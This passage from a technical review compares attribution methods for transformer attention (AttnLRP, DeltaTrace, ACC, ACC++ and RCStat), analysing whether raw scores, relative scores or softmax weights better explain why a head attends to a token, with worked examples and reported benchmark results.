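This may be because AttnLRP has a poor rule for scores, rather than because scores hardly matter to the output. The algebra of a single head favours that reading. Leaving out a token changes all the other weights, so its exact effect, including the competition between keys, is aⱼ t · (vⱼ − y) / (1 − aⱼ). CP-LRP ignores this competition and uses aⱼ(t · vⱼ). In the table above, it gives "store" no credit, although removing "store" would raise the output slightly. A method that handled softmax correctly should therefore match leave-one-out tests better than one that skips it, at least within one head.

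AttnLRP's rule has two weaknesses that You and colleagues identify. It assigns relevance even when equal scores give a uniform attention pattern that reflects no evidence from the input, and it relies on a linear approximation, which fails for large changes. The formula reveals another. If the credit arriving at a head is its contribution along t, the rule gives the score of key j a relevance of

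½ sⱼ aⱼ t · (vⱼ − y)

This is half the derivative multiplied by the raw score, whose offset is arbitrary. In the running example, the score of "Mary" has a relevance of 0.73. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the head's behaviour unchanged but raises that relevance to 3.16.

Splitting credit equally between the two factors of a product is also a convention, and the result depends on the order of multiplication. In an example from You et al., 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives them credits of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. CP-LRP avoids both this split and the softmax rule, so we can't tell from its advantage which of the two caused the errors.

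The rest of the evidence is mixed. You et al. also masked tokens from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, and measured how well the ranking separated important tokens from unimportant ones. AttnLRP did slightly better on SST (0.83 to 0.79), and CP-LRP did better on IMDB (6.75 to 6.36).

Jantsch and colleagues varied how credit is split between the content being moved and the parts that control the movement, including queries, keys and feed-forward gates. The best share for content was between 50% and 70% for ranking input tokens, but about 20% for ranking heads and neurons. This suggests that scores matter more for finding which components made a model use certain words than for finding which words it used.

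### An exact rule for finite changes

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the approximate softmax rule with an exact one. The method runs a model on the original prompt and on a reference prompt in which an end-of-sequence token replaces each token being explained. It keeps the model's response fixed and divides the difference in the response's log probability between the two runs among the replaced tokens.

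For a head, both the weights and the values can differ between the two runs. With Δ for the original minus the reference and a bar for the average of the two runs, the change in the output is exactly

Δy = Σⱼ āⱼ Δvⱼ + Σⱼ Δaⱼ v̄ⱼ

The first sum is the change due to the values and the second is the change due to the weights. An explanation with frozen weights has only a sum of the first kind. To trace the second sum to the scores, Liang and colleagues use the logarithmic mean of each weight:

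ℓⱼ = (aⱼ original − aⱼ reference) / (log aⱼ original − log aⱼ reference)

If a weight is the same in both runs, ℓⱼ is that weight. The exact change in each weight is then

Δaⱼ = ℓⱼ (Δsⱼ − Σₖ ℓₖ Δsₖ / Σₖ ℓₖ)

Since log aⱼ = sⱼ − L, the change in log aⱼ is Δsⱼ − ΔL. Multiplying this change by ℓⱼ gives Δaⱼ, by the definition of ℓⱼ. The changes in all the weights must sum to zero, so ΔL must be the weighted average of the Δsₖ in the formula.

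Suppose "Mary" scores 3 in the original run and 0 in the reference, while the other three scores stay at 1, 0 and 0. The weight on "Mary" is 0.175 in the reference and 0.810 in the original run, so ℓ is 0.414. ΔL is 1.467, and the rule gives 0.414 × (3 − 1.467) = 0.635, which is exactly the difference between the two weights. The ordinary derivative in the original run gives an estimate of only 0.46.

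Adding a constant to every score in one run doesn't change the result, because it shifts each Δsⱼ and the average by the same amount. The rule therefore avoids AttnLRP's offset problem. When the two runs are nearly identical, each ℓⱼ approaches aⱼ, and DeltaTrace gives the same effect for each score as the derivative, aⱼ t · (vⱼ − y).

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. They masked the highest-ranked tokens step by step and measured how quickly the response's probability fell. Among seven methods, DeltaTrace had the best average on 10 of the 13 tasks, and it beat AttnLRP on 12. On mathematics problems, it scored 0.232, where lower is better, compared with 0.349 for the next best method.

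In six tasks that hide facts in a long text, DeltaTrace also ranked more of the relevant tokens in its top 10% than any other method. In the task with two hidden values for one key, it found 78% of them, compared with 58% for the runner-up. AttnLRP was slightly better at finding all the supporting facts for questions that combine several sources (87.5% to 85.4%). On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace, the main competitor, on 9 of the 13 tasks in the masking test.

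These results support using a better rule to pass credit through softmax, but they don't isolate that rule's effect, because DeltaTrace also handles products, normalization and activation functions differently from AttnLRP. The masking test may also favour DeltaTrace, because the test replaces tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses for its reference.

The rule also requires both runs to have the same keys, so it can explain the effect of replacing "twitter" with another token in a web address, but not the effect of deleting it, which leaves one key fewer. The credits always add up to the measured difference, but how DeltaTrace divides it is partly a choice. When a weight and its value both change, part of the effect, ΔaⱼΔvⱼ, comes from the two changes together, and DeltaTrace credits half of it to each.

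## Tracing circuits to a relative score or to the weight itself

Gabriel Franco, Mark Crovella and their colleagues have studied the narrower question of why a head attended to one particular token. Their paper *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) linked components of GPT-2 by their direct effect on a later head's score. ACC (attention-causal communication), which Franco and Crovella presented at NeurIPS in 2025, instead explains the relative score. Its successor, ACC++, from February 2026, explains the weight. ACC and ACC++ address the same problem with many of the same tools, so comparing them is close to a direct comparison of the relative score and the weight as units of explanation.

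### The relative score

When a head attends to a token, Franco and Crovella look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions, that made it do so. If those components hadn't written in those directions, the head would not have attended to the token. Softmax makes the search difficult because it is nonlinear, so ACC replaces the weight with the relative score. With n keys available to the query, the relative score of key j is

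ρⱼ = sⱼ − (1/(n − 1)) Σₖ≠ⱼ sₖ

The relative score is linear in the scores, so ACC can split it along the singular vectors of the QK matrix and pick the smallest set whose terms add up to the whole score. It then splits the same total among the earlier components that wrote to the residual stream, and again picks the smallest set whose contributions add up to the total.

This makes sense only if the relative score has something to do with attention. The link is that any key with more than an equal share of the weight, 1/n, has a positive relative score. To prove it, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(sⱼ):

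aⱼ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ≠ⱼ exp(sₖ − sⱼ))

If aⱼ is above 1/n, the sum is below n − 1. It has n − 1 terms, so their average is below 1. The exponential function is convex, which means that the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. The average of sₖ − sⱼ over the other keys is −ρⱼ, so

exp(−ρⱼ) ≤ average of exp(sₖ − sⱼ) < 1

and ρⱼ must be positive.

If removing some signals brings the relative score to zero or below, the attention weight is at most 1/n. This gives ACC a guarantee about the attention weight, even though it never computes that weight while choosing which signals to remove.

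The converse is false. Suppose four keys score 1, 3, −5 and −5. The first key's relative score is 1 − (3 − 5 − 5)/3, or about 3.3, because the two low scores pull down the average of the other keys. But its weight is only 0.12, less than an equal share of 0.25, because the key that scores 3 takes 88% of the weight.

The same inequality shows how much the relative score does reveal:

aⱼ ≤ 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−ρⱼ))

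The relative score sets an upper limit on the weight, and the weight reaches that limit only when all the other scores are equal. In the example, the limit is 0.90.

This matters in practice because an attention sink can leave a token with a high relative score but a low weight. If a sink scores 6, a content word scores 3 and 18 other tokens score 0, the content word has a relative score of 2.7 but a weight of 0.045, slightly less than the 0.05 it would get if all 20 tokens were weighted equally.

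The relative score can also change when the weight barely does. Lowering the two scores from −5 to −8 raises the first key's relative score from 3.3 to 5.3, while its weight stays at 0.12. ACC would therefore give a component that lowered those two scores much credit for attention it hardly affected.

### How ACC++ builds its list of signals

Franco and colleagues keep the singular vectors in ACC++, which is reasonable given evidence that these directions often line up with features. But they now choose directions and components together instead of separately, so each candidate signal is what one earlier component wrote along one singular vector.

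A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has nine layers before it, each with 12 heads and a feed-forward layer. With the token embedding, that makes 118 components, and pairing each with 64 singular vectors gives about 7,500 candidates.

ACC++ then builds a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each key the head could attend to. For a signal on the query side, let o be the component's output at the query position. In the notation used earlier for singular vectors, its contribution to the score of key j is

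Cⱼ = (o · pₘ) σₘ (rₘ · xⱼ) / √d

Each column of the table adds up to the exact score of that key. (The method moves biases and rotary encoding into the vectors, so each head needs only one QK matrix.)

ACC++ searches the query and the keys separately, so it finds a set of signals for each, and the key-side signals have their own table. Removing a key-side signal takes out what a component wrote along a key direction at every key position, including those of the competing keys. A component that writes the same thing at "Mary" and "John" is therefore not counted as a reason the head attends to one more than the other.

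### Credit for the weight

To rank the candidates, Franco and colleagues use integrated gradients, a general attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. The method starts from a baseline, moves gradually to the actual input, and adds up the effect of each part along the way. Here the baseline is a row of scores that are all zero. At a point t between 0 and 1, every score is t times its actual value, and aⱼ(t) is the weight that results. A candidate's credit for the weight on key j is

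credit = ∫₀¹ aⱼ(t) (Cⱼ − Σₖ aₖ(t) Cₖ) dt

The computer approximates the integral in 64 steps.

The sum inside the brackets is the average of the signal's contributions to the keys' scores, weighted by attention. Subtracting it accounts for the competition between keys, because a signal gets credit only to the extent that it raises the score of key j by more than that average. Jantsch and colleagues trace a head's output rather than a single weight, so they subtract a similar weighted average of the keys' values.

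ACC subtracts an average too, but it counts every other key equally. At the start of the path, all the weights are 1/n, and the expression inside the integral is (n − 1)/n² times the signal's contribution to the relative score. Ranking signals by their contribution to the relative score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their effect on a head that attends to everything equally. ACC++ follows the weights from 1/n to their actual values.

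The credits of all the candidates add up to aⱼ − 1/n, the amount by which the weight exceeds an equal share. Integrating also avoids giving a signal too little credit when attention is saturated. Suppose a head has two keys and a single signal raises one key's score 6 above the other's. The slope at the end of the path is so small that the signal would get a credit of only 0.015, but the integral gives 0.498, the full difference between the actual weight and one half.

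### Removing signals until the head stops attending

ACC++ next removes the candidate signal with the most credit, recomputes the weight with the full softmax formula, and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation. They may not be the smallest possible set, because ACC++ ranks the signals only once, even though a signal's importance can change as others are removed. It also never restores a signal whose removal turned out to be unnecessary.

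A fixed threshold makes little sense, because a weight of 0.1 is unremarkable among five keys but very large among a thousand. Franco and colleagues multiplied each weight by the number of available keys, n, and plotted the distribution for each model and dataset. In every case the curve bent between 1.5 and 2.5, separating many nearly equal weights from a smaller number of large ones. They therefore set the threshold to c/n, with c between 1.5 and 2.5, where a smaller c gives larger graphs.

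With c = 2.5, the threshold is 0.17 for 15 keys and 0.0025 for 1,000. Bringing a weight of 0.9 below the threshold means lowering its log odds by 3.8 with 15 keys but by 8.2 with 1,000, so explaining the same weight generally requires removing more in a longer text. Franco and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic and leave a more principled rule to future work.

To trace a whole circuit, the procedure starts from the components that directly affect the model's answer and is applied to each head that attended strongly. It is then repeated on the heads that supplied those signals until no heads remain. The full trace takes one run of the model. The graph doesn't show why a feed-forward layer wrote a signal, so any path that reaches such a layer ends there.

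### Two signals in the running example

Suppose a "name" signal contributes 3 to the score of "Mary", 1 to "John" and nothing to "store" and "drink", while a "uniform" signal adds 5 to each. The scores are 8, 6, 5 and 5, and "Mary" still has a weight of 0.81. A list of contributions to the raw score of "Mary" would rank the uniform signal first, with 5 out of 8.

ACC++ assigns the uniform signal no credit because its contribution to "Mary" equals its weighted average at every point on the path. The name signal gets all the credit, 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56. With four keys and c = 2.5, the threshold is 0.625. Removing the name signal lowers the weight to 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the search stops.

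ACC would make the same choice here, because the uniform signal adds nothing to the relative score either. The methods give different results if we replace the uniform signal with a "filler" signal that lowers the scores of "store" and "drink" by 6. The scores are then 3, 1, −6 and −6, and the weight on "Mary" is 0.88.

| Signals present | Signal | Contribution to relative score | Credit for the weight | Weight on "Mary" without it |
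|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and uniform | Name | 2.67 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Name and uniform | Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Name and filler | Name | 2.67 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Name and filler | Filler | 4 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

The filler signal contributes more than the name signal to the relative score, and ACC needs both to reach the total of 6.67. The name signal gets more credit for the weight, however. ACC++ removes only that signal, because doing so brings the weight down to 0.50, which is below 0.625.

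The filler signal still gets 0.21 of credit, although removing it lowers the weight on "Mary" by only 0.07. Near the start of the path, "store" and "drink" have almost as much weight as the names, so pushing them down there makes a real difference. In the actual head, the name signal alone would leave them with little weight.

### Results on three models

Franco and colleagues compared ACC and ACC++ on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, using three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes the kind of sentence with "Mary" and "John" that Wang and colleagues studied. In the pronoun task, it chooses a pronoun that fits a name, and in greater-than, it completes a span of years with a later year. The table gives the average size of the graph for one prompt. There are no greater-than results for Gemma.

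| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Pronoun | GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronoun | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
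| Greater-than | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

Every graph lost nodes, from 38% of them for Pythia on IOI to 93% for Gemma on pronouns. This range is wider than the 50% to 90% in the paper's introduction. Gemma's graphs shrank the most on both of its tasks.

Part of the difference in graph size comes from compounding, because each signal that ACC++ leaves out at one head can remove a whole branch of earlier heads. If each head led back to three others instead of six, three steps would reach 27 heads instead of 216. The methods could therefore differ much less at a single head than they do in graph size.

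A smaller graph is better only if it still contains the components that matter. Franco and colleagues measured the precision and recall of their graphs against reference circuits from earlier research. ACC++ did about as well as ACC and broadly agreed with patching-based methods, which suggests that the smaller graphs retain those components. It is weaker evidence that the discarded components were spurious, because discarding only spurious components should raise precision.

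Most ACC++ signals use a single singular vector on every task and model, while ACC's signals typically use more. This is partly because each ACC++ candidate starts with one direction, so a signal has several only if the search selects the same component more than once. ACC instead chooses a set of directions for the head and then measures what each component wrote to all of them.

The interventions are a more important test because they show whether the signals affect the model's answers as well as its attention. On IOI, removing or strengthening subsets of the signals changed performance substantially, while doing the same to random signals had a much weaker effect. The residual stream vectors before and after the interventions had a cosine similarity close to 0.99 and nearly the same length, so the interventions probably didn't just break the model. But Franco and Crovella had found much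 the same for ACC's signals, so these results support both methods and don't favour either unit.

### Putting the signals into words

Franco and colleagues also tried to describe each signal in a short phrase. They took about 51,000 signals from 100 IOI prompts across the three models. For each signal, they collected 40 passages of ordinary text in which it was strongest and asked a language model what the marked tokens had in common. A second language model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those passages and 20 random ones.

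A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often for the strong passages than for the random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, in the same order, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Earlier work with sparse autoencoder features had reached 0.76. A description that passes this test does better than chance but could still be far from correct.

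The descriptions also leave out the competition between keys, which ACC++ was designed to include by using the full softmax to choose which signals enter the graph. To find passages for a signal, Franco and colleagues multiply how far the query vector points along the signal's query direction by how far the key vector points along the matching key direction. This product measures a contribution to the score of one pair of tokens, so the signal's label describes a match between one query and one key. A passage can rank highly even if the signal raises every key's score equally, or if the head attends to something else.

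Even so, the labels can be informative. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", a name-copying head in GPT-2 attends from the last "to" to "Kelly". Four earlier heads write a signal at "Kelly" that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and another head writes the matching signal at "to". When the right name comes first in the sentence, that signal doesn't help, and the same head relies on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure. The weight on the right name could be the same in both sentences even though different signals produced it.

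This difference in the signals was systematic. When Franco and colleagues grouped each model's graphs by similarity, GPT-2's groups matched the order of the two names, while Pythia's matched the wording of the sentence. In a multilingual model, graphs for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions shared many components, but some signals were language-specific.

### Why the smaller graphs don't settle the question

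ACC++ explains the weight instead of the relative score, and it also forms candidates differently. Either change could shrink the graphs, so needing fewer components doesn't show that the weight is the better unit. If ACC selects five directions for a head, it measures a component on all five, even if the component wrote a useful signal along only one. Splitting components by direction lets the search keep the useful part and discard the rest, whichever unit it explains.

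The stopping rules also differ. ACC collects contributions until they account for the whole relative score, and removing them all would lower the weight to 1/n or less. ACC++ stops once the weight is below c/n, which is up to 2.5 times 1/n. With 15 keys, c = 2.5 and a starting weight of 0.59, the log odds must fall by 2.0 to reach the ACC++ threshold and by 3.0 to reach 1/n. ACC often has to remove even more, because the relative score can stay positive long after the weight has fallen below 1/n. Some of the extra components in ACC's graphs may be there only because its stopping rule requires a larger reduction.

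Franco and colleagues show that many of ACC's components aren't needed to bring the weight below the threshold, which is a fair criticism of ACC's graphs as explanations of the weight. But their result doesn't show how many of those components ACC would have kept if it had chosen from better candidates and stopped at the same point.

An ablation could separate these effects by testing both ways of forming candidates with both units. ACC and ACC++ are two of the four combinations. The more useful of the other two would keep ACC++'s candidates but rank them by their contribution to the relative score, which is Cⱼ minus its average over the other keys. Every version should remove signals until the actual weight falls below the same threshold. If the relative-score version needed about as many signals as ACC++, the better candidates and the earlier stop would explain most of the shrinkage. If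 it needed many more, the choice of unit would matter a great deal.

Ranking ACC's candidates by credit for the weight, the fourth combination, would show whether the unit helps without the finer candidates. The comparison should count signals one head at a time, on the same heads and tokens, because small differences compound across a whole graph. It should also include prompts with strong attention sinks or several closely competing keys, where the relative score is least reliable. When all the competing keys score about the same, the two rankings should nearly agree.

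### RCStat and scores for choosing heads

In *RCSTAT*, Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compare scores with weights more directly, but for a different purpose. They want to find which part of a prompt supports a given part of the model's answer, and which heads to consult to do so. They argue that softmax hides useful differences between moderately high scores, especially when an attention sink takes most of the weight.

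Mahapatra and colleagues compare the scores between answer tokens and prompt tokens (X) with the scores among answer tokens (Y) in one head. Their measure is the average of max(X − Y, 0), so it is high when the head matches answer tokens to the prompt more strongly than to each other. Computing this average over every combination is slow for long answers, so they use an upper limit that depends only on how the distributions of X and Y overlap.

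They then picked 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1-8B, once by applying the measure to scores and once to weights. The table shows how often the selected heads identified the right passage on two datasets.

| Heads used | QuoteSum | VERI-GRAN |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 90.5% | 77.9% |
| Top 20 by scores | 93.9% | 79.4% |
| Top 20 by weights | 90.0% | 71.3% |
| Bottom 20 by scores | 29.5% | 2.8% |
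| Bottom 20 by weights | 35.7% | 4.7% |

Scores were better at identifying both the useful heads and the useless ones. Choosing heads by their weights was worse than using all of them. VERI-GRAN has only 200 examples, so the 8-point gap there comes from about 16 examples, but the gap is in the same direction on QuoteSum, which has 1,300.

A full row of attention weights determines every score difference in that row, so softmax mostly changes the scale. For example, weights of 0.001 and 0.01 differ by only 0.009, while their scores differ by 2.3. Mahapatra and colleagues conclude that scores contain more of the information that distinguishes heads, but the algebra suggests that the change of scale may explain some of this advantage. Applying the measure to the logarithms of the weights would restore the score differences and show how much of the advantage comes from scale alone.

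The measure has its own weakness. It compares scores from different queries, so adding a constant to all of one query's scores would change the result without changing anything the model does. This may not do much harm in practice. Mahapatra and colleagues also tried a version that compares scores only within the same query, using it to decide which keys a model can discard to save memory. When they discarded half the keys from the 8-billion-parameter model, the relative error in the head outputs was 0.16 with that version and 0.10 with the original.

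RCStat is therefore evidence that scores are a convenient scale for ranking heads. It doesn't help decide whether the relative score or the weight better explains why a head attended to a token, because it doesn't trace either one back to the components that caused it.
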